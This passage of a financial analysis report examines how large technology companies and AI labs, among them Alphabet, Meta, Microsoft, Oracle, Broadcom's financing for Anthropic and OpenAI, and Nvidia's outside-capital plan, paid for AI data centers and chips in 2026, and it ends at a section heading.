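Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on the day after its October results, their worst day on record (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thought investors were punishing Alphabet for funding its data centers with shareholders' money. Lango called this a "how do we pay for it" problem, since there was clearly demand. But investors also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to funding. Google Search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was taking business from search. The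 fall in the share price therefore doesn't show how much each worry contributed.

The fall in Alphabet's share price did not make it much harder for the company to raise money by selling new shares. A company whose share price drops 12% has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet's after-hours loss of more than 11%, or $280 billion, implies a market value of about $2.5 trillion before the results, so the $84.8 billion offering was about 3% of the company. Another sale of that size would dilute existing owners slightly more than the first did, but repeated sales at falling prices would dilute them much more.

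There is better evidence that suppliers limited Alphabet. In July its managers warned that profit margins would suffer because supply constraints had led the company to rent computing capacity from other cloud providers, which cost more than using its own. A company short of money would not choose the more expensive option. Alphabet evidently had the money and the customers, but couldn't get enough of its own data centers running in time. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, still more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its profit margin rose to 36.2%.

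### Meta: raising money before it runs out

On 26 October, Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders, its largest equity sale, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*. TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026) reports that the first $35 billion consists of $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock. This preferred stock pays a fixed dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares, so Meta never has to repay the money.

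Meta intended to sell the other $60 billion in shares gradually at market prices, after a new class of non-voting shares starts trading in early 2027, but it hadn't settled the terms. It had created the new class only the week before (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*).

Meta had ample cash when it made the announcement. At the end of September it had $82.5 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for almost ten years. Its long-term debt was $80.9 billion. The fundraising makes sense only as preparation for much higher spending, some of it due almost immediately. Meta spent $31 billion in the second quarter and $34.9 billion in the third. If it spent no more in the first quarter than in the second, it would need to spend at least $38 billion in the fourth to reach the bottom of its range for the year.

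Selling shares is usually the most expensive way to raise money. Meta's managers may have chosen it because they wanted money they wouldn't have to repay, in case AI revenue came late. They may also have expected lenders to charge more for further debt. The announcement doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

The non-voting shares also let Meta raise money without weakening the control that Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds through voting shares. Large sales of ordinary shares would gradually weaken that control, and a founder who refused to accept this could limit a company's spending even while investors were offering more money.

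Investors' reactions to the spending were mixed. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, when it reported its first negative free cash flow in over a decade, and fell only about 1.4% on the morning it announced the share sale. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected more questions about how Meta would finance itself, but thought its AI business would eventually make money. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares. This is a small part of the total, but KSL says it added to concern about money circulating between AI companies and their suppliers.

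Meta also plans to free up some money by shifting investment away from Reality Labs, its virtual reality business. It expects the unit's loss to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027. The saving of $3–4 billion is less than 3% of Meta's capital expenditure. It is also far less than the $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge ordered in October over the misuse of users' data in the Cambridge Analytica affair, which Meta plans to appeal.

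On this evidence, Meta's managers still decided how much the company built in 2026. They have made themselves more dependent on shareholders for 2027, at least if they want to spend the other $60 billion.

### Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale

Microsoft's free cash flow remained positive in the quarter that ended in September, despite capital investment that Radar Digital's *Microsoft issues US$ 25 billion in bonds after exit offer* (2026) puts at $45.2 billion. It still offered investors about $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, its first investment-grade sale in the US for more than nine years, according to Azhar's *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (2026). It announced the pricing of the full $25 billion the next day, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026). Because the notes are unsecured, the lenders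 have a claim on Microsoft as a whole but no particular data center to seize if it fails to pay.

Microsoft offered the debt in ten parts, maturing in two to 40 years, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. The banks initially guided investors to expect the 40-year bonds to yield up to 1.35 percentage points more than US government bonds, and analysts thought the yield on the long bonds might exceed 6%.

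Investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft was selling, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026). That implies orders of over $100 billion. Investors often request more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, so real demand was probably lower, though even half that amount would have been twice what Microsoft was selling.

Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only public US companies with the highest credit rating, AAA, from both Moody's and S&P. Yet the opening premium on Microsoft's 40-year bonds was about the same as on similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings. Lenders did not seem to be charging mainly for the risk that Microsoft would fail to repay. This fits a Fed official's explanation in September that spreads on the large cloud companies' debt were wide because there was a lot of it and it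 would take a long time to mature. The opening premium reflects what the banks thought they had to offer, though strong demand might have lowered it before the sale closed, as often happens.

Microsoft could easily afford those terms. If all $25 billion cost 6%, the interest would be $1.5 billion a year, less than 1% of Microsoft's planned capital expenditure for 2026. But $25 billion pays for only about seven weeks of investment at the September quarter's pace. A company investing at that pace and relying on bonds alone would need seven sales of this size a year.

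The large cloud companies do not yet rely on bonds alone. InternetUA reports that the largest US technology companies had sold $387 billion of bonds since the start of 2025. Actual and planned capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2025 and 2026 totals about $1.15 trillion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same companies, and some of the bond money went to other purposes, but bonds can't have paid for much more than a third of the spending. Cash from older businesses paid for most of the rest.

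Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company was prepared to raise more money when market conditions were favorable. Microsoft seems able to choose when to do so, and neither investors nor its own cash flow seems to have limited it. The company had also offered about 60,000 employees, 27% of its staff, the option to leave voluntarily. Its managers may want to spend less on salaries and more on chips, but the bond sale gives no reason to think they had to.

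### Leasing chips through a separate owner

A company can also lease chips instead of buying them. On the same day as Meta's announcement, SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, said an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX. SpaceX is not one of the five large cloud companies, but the deal is a useful comparison with Microsoft's bond. The principal, the amount to repay before interest, is about $40 billion.

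The arrangement resembles the special-purpose companies in the first section, so whoever finances it depends on SpaceX's rent and the resale value of the chips. Microsoft's bondholders rely on all its businesses for repayment, so they don't need to consider the resale value of its servers.

A large lease like this can still be expensive. As an illustration, if SpaceX repaid the $40 billion in equal amounts over five years at the 8% rate from the previous section, it would pay about $10 billion a year, or about $50 billion in total. Microsoft got the use of $25 billion for up to 40 years and pays only the interest until each bond matures, so it has much longer to find out whether its data centers pay off. A lender who relies on AI chips needs the money back sooner because the chips have a short life.

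### Oracle's higher cost of debt

Oracle is the weakest borrower of the five, judged by the cost of insuring its debt. A lender can insure a loan with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower fails to repay, in return for a yearly premium. At the time of Microsoft's bond sale, the premium was about 2.75% of the insured amount for Oracle and 1.16% for Meta. According to InternetUA, premiums had risen markedly for the companies with weaker credit ratings.

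The premium gives a rough idea of how likely the market thinks a default is. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, they would lose 60%, so a fair premium is about 0.6 times the yearly chance of default. On that assumption, Oracle's premium implies a chance of about 4.6% a year, or 21% over five years. For Meta the figures are 1.9% and 9%.

These numbers almost certainly overstate the risk of default. Sellers of insurance want a profit for bearing the risk, and lenders worried about AI in general may buy insurance on Oracle as a convenient hedge, which pushes up the price. The gap between Oracle and Meta is probably a better guide than either figure alone, but it may partly reflect which company people prefer to bet against.

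A similar gap in borrowing costs would matter most for buildings. Suppose safe debt yields 5% and each company pays that plus its insurance premium, for a total of 7.75% for Oracle and 6.16% for Meta. The loan formula in the previous section then puts Oracle's yearly payments about 4% above Meta's on a five-year loan for chips, and about 13% above on a 20-year loan for a building. Oracle could still afford most of the projects that Meta could build at a profit, but it would have to drop some.

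Oracle's program is also small next to the others. Ma gives a projection of nearly $800 billion for all five companies in 2026. Subtracting the $720–740 billion in the table leaves roughly $60–80 billion for Oracle, though this is a rough estimate because the totals come from different forecasters. Oracle has less room for error on that sum than Microsoft has on $170 billion. Of the three groups, investors are the most likely to limit Oracle's spending, mainly through the price they charge. A high insurance premium is a sign that borrowing is expensive for Oracle, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone has refused it a loan.

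Amazon has the largest spending plan of the group, but its long bonds carried about the same premium as those of AAA-rated Microsoft. It therefore seems unlikely that investors were limiting its construction. Any limit more likely came from its managers or suppliers, but the price of its bonds doesn't show which.

### More than $3 trillion of commitments

By late October 2026, the five companies had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total includes data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The Fed's $3 trillion in the previous section is a different figure, which covers leases and guarantees for data centers.

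A commitment is a contract to pay later. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year on a building that will open in 2028. Its commitments rise by $15 billion when it signs, but it pays the rent from 2028 to 2042. An order for chips becomes spending when the supplier delivers them, so a delay at the factory postpones the payment. The company may be able to cancel some orders for a fee.

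Part of the $3 trillion will go to electricity and ordinary rent, which are running costs. They reduce operating cash flow and don't count as capital expenditure. A company that leases a data center can therefore report lower capital expenditure and higher free cash flow in the first years than one that builds its own, although both owe large sums.

Alphabet and Meta account for much of the total. Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Meta had about $825 billion. Each company's commitments equal about 6.4 years of its operating cash flow at the pace of the first nine months of 2026. Spread over 10 or 15 years, the payments would take roughly half of the cash their businesses now bring in, which is a heavy burden but manageable if the businesses keep growing.

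Lease commitments would matter more if money became scarce, because a company can postpone a data center it hasn't started but still has to pay rent on one it has leased. The more spending it has committed to, the more any cut has to fall on new projects. Commitments that helped these companies secure scarce capacity in 2026 could therefore make their construction more sensitive to a later shortage of capital.

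### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasters disagree on how quickly spending will grow. Melissa Otto of S&P Global put technology infrastructure spending at $404 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Ma projects less, $1 trillion a year for the five large cloud companies from 2027 through 2030. The $200 billion difference for 2027 is about as much as Alphabet plans to spend in 2026, though the two forecasts may not cover the same companies.

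Five days before the Singapore panel, Edwards (2026) reported in *AI is heading toward a cash-flow negative inflection point* that Wall Street expected spending to slow in 2027 as the AI industry as a whole began to spend more cash than it brings in. Edwards cited Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, whose recent paper includes a chart of "how quickly this financing constraint is tightening". Osmonbekov connects this to Hock Tan's similar argument.

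In Otto's figures, spending growth slows from 96% in 2026 to 52% in 2027, but the annual increase in dollars rises slightly, from $386 billion to $410 billion. Builders would therefore need more new money in 2027 than in the year before. Only the lower projection shows a slowdown in the ordinary sense, with spending rising by about $200 billion in 2027 and then not growing for three years.

Neither forecast shows that a shortage of money would cause spending to level off. It might also level off because builders can't get power connections or run out of projects worth doing. Forecasts made during 2026 have tended to be too low. Analysts expected Alphabet to plan $187.8 billion of capital expenditure just before it announced $195–205 billion, and their estimate for Meta rose by more than $14 billion between April and October.

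Alphabet's need for outside money could grow quickly. Gerut reports that its capital expenditure is expected to rise by 50%, from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. At the pace of the first nine months, its business will bring in about $170 billion of operating cash in 2026, leaving about $30 billion to find elsewhere. If operating cash then grows by 13%, as it did over those nine months, it will reach about $192 billion in 2027, and the gap will more than triple to about $108 billion.

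Alphabet could probably raise that much, since it announced a single equity offering of $84.8 billion in 2026. It is harder to predict what would happen if several of the five needed such sums in the same year. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst whom Ma quotes, expects them to keep their access to financing because their balance sheets are strong. He also thinks somewhat scarcer capital would be healthy, because companies would choose projects more carefully and be less likely to build too much. If he is right, much of the pressure would fall on borrowers with weaker finances.

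## Broadcom's debt financing of chips for Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike the large cloud companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to pay for their chips, and Broadcom has been helping them find outside money. When Hock Tan spoke in Singapore on 12 October 2026, Broadcom was arranging about $60 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and was in early talks about similar financing for OpenAI's. The Anthropic deal went ahead two weeks later, although some of the banks had considered dropping out. Broadcom doesn't appear to have completed a deal for OpenAI by early December.

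### The $35 billion deal of June 2026

In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a platform to finance custom AI chips (Broadcom, 2026). They want it to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. The industry measures data centers by the electric power they use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first transaction provided $35 billion for more than one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic.

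Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, called the deal the largest private financing ever. The investors committed at the start to supply the money over several years. This suits a chip buyer, who needs the money only as the chips arrive but wants to be sure of getting it. The commitment also makes it harder for lenders to back out if they lose confidence in AI partway through.

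Broadcom promised to cover payments on the largest senior portions of the debt, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Communications Today. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, puts that promise at up to $29 billion, or 83% of the $35 billion total. The lenders passed roughly half of the debt on to other investors, so there was demand for it, at least with Broadcom backing most of it.

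### From $60 billion to $63 billion

By August Broadcom was seeking more debt. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, reported that it was in talks with the same two firms about borrowing more than $60 billion for Anthropic and others. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, described a larger plan, with $60–70 billion of senior debt and perhaps another $30 billion of junior debt. At the start of October, The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) put the package at $60 billion for Anthropic and other companies.

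It isn't clear what became of the other $30–40 billion. Lenders may have been unwilling to supply it, or Broadcom may have split off OpenAI's share, since it was discussing about $30 billion for OpenAI separately by 8 October. The second explanation fits the numbers well but is only a guess.

龙, in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资*, reports that by early October banks had begun inviting other lenders to join a $42 billion senior loan, while Blackstone was leading $18 billion of junior debt and had committed $9 billion from its own funds. According to a 6 October headline on the same site, Wallstreetcn, the junior debt would have to wait for Anthropic's initial public offering. Broadcom's promise didn't cover the junior lenders, so they had good reason to wait. A successful offering would raise money from shareholders that Anthropic could use to pay its rent, and the filing would let lenders see its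 accounts.

The companies announced the $63 billion financing on 26 October in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley were arranging the senior debt, which two people familiar with the deal told Reuters was about $43.5 billion. That leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* gives $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, but these figures total only $60 billion and probably come from the earlier version of the deal.

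Some of the $63 billion may not have had a lender yet. The announcement names Blackstone as the sole provider of "the committed portion" of the junior debt, which implies that the rest was uncommitted. If Blackstone was still providing $9 billion, the arrangers had about $10.5 billion left to find. Anthropic filed for its public offering on the same day, according to KSL, so the junior debt may well have been on hold until the offering, as the headline suggested.

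### Who owns the chips and who owes the money

The money in the October deal moves in five steps:

1. The banks, Blackstone and any later investors lend to a new special-purpose company.
2. That company buys custom AI chips and network equipment from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in 2027.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic pays rent, and the company uses the rent to repay its lenders.
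5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' loss.

Anthropic therefore neither owns the chips nor borrows the $63 billion, but it still takes on a fixed obligation that works much like a debt. According to 董, Anthropic stated in its filing for the public offering that it expects to pay more than $125.2 billion to lease Broadcom's chips.

This figure allows a rough estimate of the interest rate, which nobody has published. The June and October financings total $98 billion. If the rent covers exactly those two, Anthropic will pay 28% more than the lenders put in. On a five-year loan with equal payments, that corresponds to interest of a little under 9% a year. The true rate could be quite different, because the rent may also pay for other equipment or run for longer than five years.

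Anthropic's filing also mentions a loan of up to $42 billion from Broadcom itself, according to Dina's *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026), which cites Reuters. The amount matches the senior debt in the early October plan, so this is probably the same arrangement. But AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) treats the two amounts as separate. If Broadcom does lend $42 billion of its own on top of supporting the banks' loan, it has roughly twice as much at stake in Anthropic.

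The filing warns of potential conflicts of interest. One could arise if Anthropic ran short of money in 2028 and wanted to cut its computing costs by switching to another company's chips. Broadcom would want to keep the orders, but it would also want Anthropic to save money because it has promised to cover Anthropic's default.

### What Broadcom has promised

董 relays the terms from a filing that Broadcom made in the same week. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must make up any difference between 72.5% of the amount outstanding on the lease and what the equipment sells for:

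Broadcom's payment = 72.5% × amount outstanding − sale value of the equipment

If the equipment sells for more than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom pays nothing. 72.5% of $60 billion is $43.5 billion, the reported size of the senior debt. This fits the October announcement, in which Broadcom supports an amount equal to the senior debt. The remaining $3 billion of the $63 billion might be for fees, or for interest due before Anthropic starts paying rent.

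The table shows how the losses would be divided if Anthropic defaulted before repaying any of the $60 billion outstanding on the lease. It assumes the lenders recover nothing from Anthropic itself. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 15 | 28.5 | 0 | 19.5 |

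The senior lenders lose money only if neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can pay, so they are in effect lending to Broadcom, with the chips as extra security. The junior lenders are relying on Anthropic to pay. If it defaults, a fall of about a third in the value of the equipment is enough for them to lose their whole investment.

The share of the debt without Broadcom's support also grew, from at least $6 billion out of $35 billion in June to about $19.5 billion out of $63 billion in October. If the arrangers find buyers for all of the junior debt, investors will have taken on over three times as much of Anthropic's own risk as they did in June. That would count against the idea that money for AI was drying up, though these investors presumably want a high return for the risk.

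### When the chips lose value early

AI chips lose value much faster than buildings because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. Once an old chip costs more to run than its output sells for, it is nearly worthless, even if it still works.

Early loss of value in the chips hurts the lenders only if Anthropic also defaults. Otherwise Anthropic bears the cost, because it must keep paying rent on outdated chips while competitors lease better ones. But weak demand for AI could cause a default and low chip prices at the same time.

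Lenders can limit this risk by being repaid quickly. The banks plan to turn about half of the senior loan into bonds that mature in around five years, with the borrower repaying part of the principal before then. The lenders' risk then depends on whether the debt shrinks faster than the value of the chips.

Suppose Anthropic pays off the $60 billion in equal payments over five years at 8%. After two years it still owes about $38.7 billion, and Broadcom's promise covers $28.1 billion of that. If the equipment sells for 40% of its original price, or $24 billion, Broadcom has to pay about $4 billion. If it sells for only 20%, Broadcom pays about $16 billion. Broadcom's cost depends heavily on resale prices, which nobody can know in advance because no one has yet had to sell custom AI chips on this scale.

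Custom chips are also harder to resell than general-purpose ones, because few other companies have software that runs well on them. Anthropic's chips are a partial exception because Google, which develops them with Broadcom, uses the same family of chips in its own data centers and could take over some of Anthropic's. OpenAI's chips have no natural user besides OpenAI, so a lender who seized them might find no buyer at a reasonable price. An OpenAI deal should therefore need more support from Broadcom, or a higher interest rate, than the Anthropic deal did.

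### Why lenders want a chip supplier's credit

Anthropic is a young company with steep losses, and the lenders need it to pay rent for years. *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026) notes that Broadcom is profitable and has an A− credit rating from S&P. That rating is comfortably investment grade.

The rating affects who can lend as well as what they charge. Many insurers and pension funds keep most of their money in investment-grade debt, and some have rules that stop them from buying much else. They couldn't lend Anthropic tens of billions of dollars on its own credit even if it offered them 15% interest. With Broadcom's support, the banks can hope to sell about $21 billion of the senior debt to these investors as ordinary high-grade bonds.

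Even a small borrower can struggle to raise money without a strong backer. 董 relays a Wall Street Journal report about a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, a start-up that rents out AI computing power. Morgan Stanley was trying to sell about $300 million of bonds for the project. It had roughly doubled the yield and still found few buyers, according to managers of debt funds. These managers may exaggerate, because they are potential buyers who would like a lower price. Morgan Stanley was also helping to arrange a loan more than 100 times as large for Anthropic's chips, and Broadcom's support probably explains much of the difference between the two deals.

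Broadcom accepts the risk because it makes money on the chips. If it kept 40% of $60 billion in sales as profit, it would earn $24 billion. With a one-in-five chance of having to pay lenders $15 billion, the promise would cost it $3 billion on average, which is a good trade if the sales wouldn't have happened otherwise. Broadcom can also judge better than a bank how long the chips will be useful and who else might want them. The average is a little misleading, though, because Broadcom would probably have to pay in a bad year for chip sales.

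This is vendor financing, and critics call it circular because Broadcom helps raise the money that its customer's landlord spends on Broadcom's chips. Most of that money comes from outsiders. In the October deal, Broadcom sells equipment for cash but keeps some risk, which is much safer than selling on credit and waiting for Anthropic to pay.

### The banks' last-minute demands

The October deal came close to failing. 董, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the banks considered leaving in the weeks before the announcement because interest rates had risen, AI seemed riskier and the pay seemed too low. Hock Tan negotiated with senior bankers over the final weekend. He agreed to a higher interest rate on the loan and a stronger promise to cover losses, and the banks stayed.

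Bankers bargaining over price have a reason to threaten to leave, so the deal may have been safer than it looked. But they also had real grounds for worry. Banks that arrange a loan this large promise the money, then sell part of the debt to investors. Until they sell it, they have less capacity to make other loans. Many were still dealing with earlier AI loans. Some had sold theirs at a discount to free up room, and others had kept them and had less room for new ones.

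The timing adds to the risk because the banks have already agreed to a ceiling on the interest rate but plan to sell the bonds in early 2027 at the soonest, around the time the chips arrive. Suppose the ceiling is 6% and investors want 7% by then. A five-year loan with equal yearly payments would sell for about $97.30 per $100, and the banks would lose about $560 million on $21 billion of debt. They might earn that back in fees. They could also keep the debt, but then they would have less to lend to the next project.

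Apollo, which led the June deal, took part in the August talks but does not appear among the October lenders. The Journal reported that Apollo hadn't finished selling the June debt to other investors, while Apollo's spokesperson said it had sold everything it meant to. A firm already holding too much Anthropic debt might sit out the next deal. Apollo wasn't short of money overall, because SpaceX announced its chip lease with an Apollo affiliate on the same day, so any limit Apollo had reached was probably on lending to Anthropic.

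Financing for Anthropic's chips cost more than Broadcom had hoped, but it was still available. Lenders demanded more protection as well as more interest, which suggests that some were getting close to refusing. Even so, the deal was $3 billion larger than the early October plan, and the banks had committed their part before Broadcom was due to deliver the first chips. There is no sign that a shortage of money delayed any of those chips.

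### OpenAI's chips: $30 billion or more than $50 billion

Shortly before the Singapore panel, two news reports published within a day or so of each other gave different figures for the OpenAI financing. According to 龙, Bloomberg reported preliminary talks about $30 billion of debt, with no formal process under way. The Wall Street Journal reported that Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion and had approached Apollo and Blackstone, according to 信報's *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持*.

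The $30 billion figure and the Journal's higher one are probably estimates of the same planned deal, since both reports concern the same custom chips and describe the talks as early. The deal is unlikely to have grown between the reports, because a deal at that stage wouldn't usually grow by two thirds in a day. The smaller figure might cover only the senior debt. If senior debt made up 69% of the total, as in the Anthropic deal, $30 billion would imply a total of about $43 billion, which is closer to the Journal's figure but still below it. Or people involved in the talks may have had different sums in mind.

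OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in 2025 to deploy 10 gigawatts of these chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. It had been unclear who would fund even the first 1.3 gigawatts. The June deal for Anthropic cost at most $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 1.3 gigawatts would cost up to $45 billion, so either reported sum appears to be for an early stage of the deployment. The Journal mentioned up to several gigawatts, but $50 billion would pay for that many only if OpenAI's chips were much cheaper than Anthropic's.

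Neither company seems to have announced a financing by early December. That isn't yet a bad sign, because the Journal's sources expected a deal by the end of the year, and 龙's account of the Singapore panel mentions only a preliminary agreement by then. OpenAI plans to start using its first custom chips, called Jalapeño, in late 2026 and to deploy them more widely in 2027, so a deal signed in early 2027 might still be in time for most of them. If there is no deal by mid-2027 and Broadcom has chips ready to ship, that would be much better evidence for Hock Tan's warning than anything in the Anthropic deal.

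### How far Broadcom's credit can stretch

Broadcom's support for the two Anthropic deals could reach about $73 billion, more than all its revenue from AI semiconductors since late 2023. It would have to pay that much only if Anthropic defaulted almost at once and the chips turned out to be worthless, but rating agencies still take such promises into account. S&P called the first part of the June financing credit negative for Broadcom, Miller reports. Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it did several of these deals in a short time.

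Broadcom's plans would require several more financing deals. The company reportedly expects to supply Anthropic with chips for 5 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, and OpenAI with chips for 5 gigawatts in 2028. The total of 20 gigawatts is about what the platform with Apollo and Blackstone is meant to support by 2028. At $35 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $700 billion. The real price is probably lower, since the June deal covered more than one gigawatt, but even half that price would bring the total to $350 billion, compared with the $98 billion raised in the two completed deals.

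If Broadcom supported 69% of the debt each time, its promises would reach roughly $240 billion at the lower price and $480 billion at the higher one. Some of the earlier debt would be gone by then, and Anthropic might pay for some of its chips with money from its public offering. Still, it's hard to see how Broadcom could promise so much and keep its credit rating. If the rating fell, lenders would find its promises less reassuring, and each new deal would need more support or a higher interest rate.

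Lenders could then decline to finance Anthropic's and OpenAI's chips even with plenty of money to lend, because no company with strong enough credit would be left to guarantee the rent. This seems the most plausible way for Hock Tan's warning to come true for Broadcom's own customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid it by becoming profitable enough to borrow on their own credit, or by finding other backers. 董 reports that Google has committed $20 billion of funding to Anthropic, which would help but is less than these plans require.

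### What Hock Tan knew, and what he stood to gain

On 12 October Hock Tan probably knew more than almost anyone else about financing AI infrastructure. Broadcom had spent about two months raising money for Anthropic. Its banks were inviting other lenders to join a $42 billion loan, and some of them may already have been reconsidering. Tan also knew how many more chips he hoped to sell in 2027 and 2028, and that each new customer financing might need Broadcom's credit. His remark seems to reflect his experience of a difficult fundraising that was still under way.

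Tan also had a lot to gain from cheap funding for his customers, but it isn't clear that the warning helped him get it. A borrower who says publicly that money is scarce is telling lenders they can charge more, and two weeks later his lenders charged more. On that view, the remark went against his interest and deserves more trust.

However, Tan was speaking at a bank's conference to an audience that included investors, in a region from which Broadcom had raised little money for these deals. By telling them that AI mostly lacks money, he could have been inviting them to supply it. He could also have been preparing Broadcom's shareholders for late orders by blaming lenders in advance. None of the reports shows that he intended either.

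After the deal was done, Tan said in Broadcom's 26 October announcement that it showed there is "capital available to finance such growth". This is consistent with what he said in Singapore if he meant there that money might run short later. But the press release was meant to promote Broadcom's own financing, so he was unlikely to criticize the banks in it.

The banks' behavior is better evidence than either statement because their own money was at risk. They were willing to lend $43.5 billion for one young company's chips, but only with Broadcom's backing and at a higher rate than they had first accepted. Their planned bond sale in 2027 will test whether insurers and other cautious investors want the debt on those terms.

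## Nvidia's plan to bring in $500 billion of outside money

On 10 August 2026, two months before Hock Tan spoke in Singapore, Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with six financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) to "mobilize over $500 billion of ..." for AI infrastructure "over time". In a blog post about the plan, Nvidia described access to capital as "uneven". It said many AI companies wanted computing power but couldn't yet get financing on the scale or at the cost they needed to build quickly.

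Nvidia's revenue was $116 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, the $500 billion would pay for about a year of the company's sales if customers spent all of it on Nvidia's products.

The plan was partly a response to Broadcom. Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo had worked for months on loans for buyers of Nvidia's chips, but progress was slow, according to 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026). Then, in June, Apollo and Blackstone announced the $35 billion financing of Anthropic's Broadcom chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, was irate and called several Wall Street leaders to California to demand a bigger deal, according to *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). The three original firms learned only days before the plan's announcement that KKR, BlackRock and Brookfield would join them.

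### Money promised and money hoped for

The six firms signed memorandums of understanding, which record the parties' intentions and usually aren't binding. The companies stated in their release, which Brookfield also published, that the partnerships "remain subject to execution of the final agreements". The memorandums are only a few pages long, according to 金融界's *华尔街承诺为英伟达动员5000亿美元融资，至今尚未投放一分钱* (2026). They cover the fundraising target, the likely customers and the principle that Nvidia would offer credit support case by case, but none of the firms promised to raise a particular sum.

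"Mobilize" also commits the firms to less than "lend" would. They mostly invest other people's money, so they were offering to look for suitable deals and invite their clients to take part. Huang said he approached only six firms and none turned him down (Gillespie, 2026). That is weak evidence that they are ready to lend, since a firm risked almost nothing by signing.

Several other sums appear in accounts of the plan.

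| Amount | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | The size Huang first wanted | Not adopted |
| Over $500 billion | Outside money the platforms aim to raise | Non-binding target |
| Up to $125 billion | Nvidia's support, if it backed 25% of all $500 billion | Nvidia would decide case by case |
| Up to $118 billion | Other guarantees by Nvidia, mostly for OpenAI | Nvidia had paid nothing by 25 October |
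| Zero | Money the platforms had supplied by mid-November | First deal expected in 2027 at the earliest |

Pitcher and colleagues reported on 18 November that the plan had not yet produced a deal, citing people familiar with the matter. No first deal had been reported by early December.

### Who would borrow, and whose money it would be

Each firm would run its own platform and choose its own deals. The borrowers would be frontier labs, AI clouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) and other businesses. The large cloud companies don't need such a scheme, and many of them are developing their own chips. 金融界 reported in September that Nvidia wanted to depend less on them, which gave Nvidia a commercial reason to help weaker buyers even if its total sales weren't at risk.

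Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) assumes that the money would come from long-term investors such as insurers and pension funds. Some of the six firms own insurers. Apollo, for example, owns Athene, which sells retirement products, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. An insurer that sells pensions collects money now and pays it out over decades, so it wants investments that bring in steady income. Loans for chips could provide that at a higher yield than government bonds, but they would probably last only about five years, and the insurer would then have to reinvest the money. An investment in a power plant would last longer.

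The firms also hoped to turn chip loans into a standard product. A lender can bundle many similar loans and sell shares of the bundle to investors, which is called securitization. Investors then don't have to study every borrower, and one default costs each of them little. But the chip loans in a bundle could all go bad for the same reason. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) points out that such deals assume no AI lab will find a far more efficient way to do the same work. If one did, demand for chips could fall everywhere at once, and spreading the money over 50 borrowers would help little.

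### What would secure the loans

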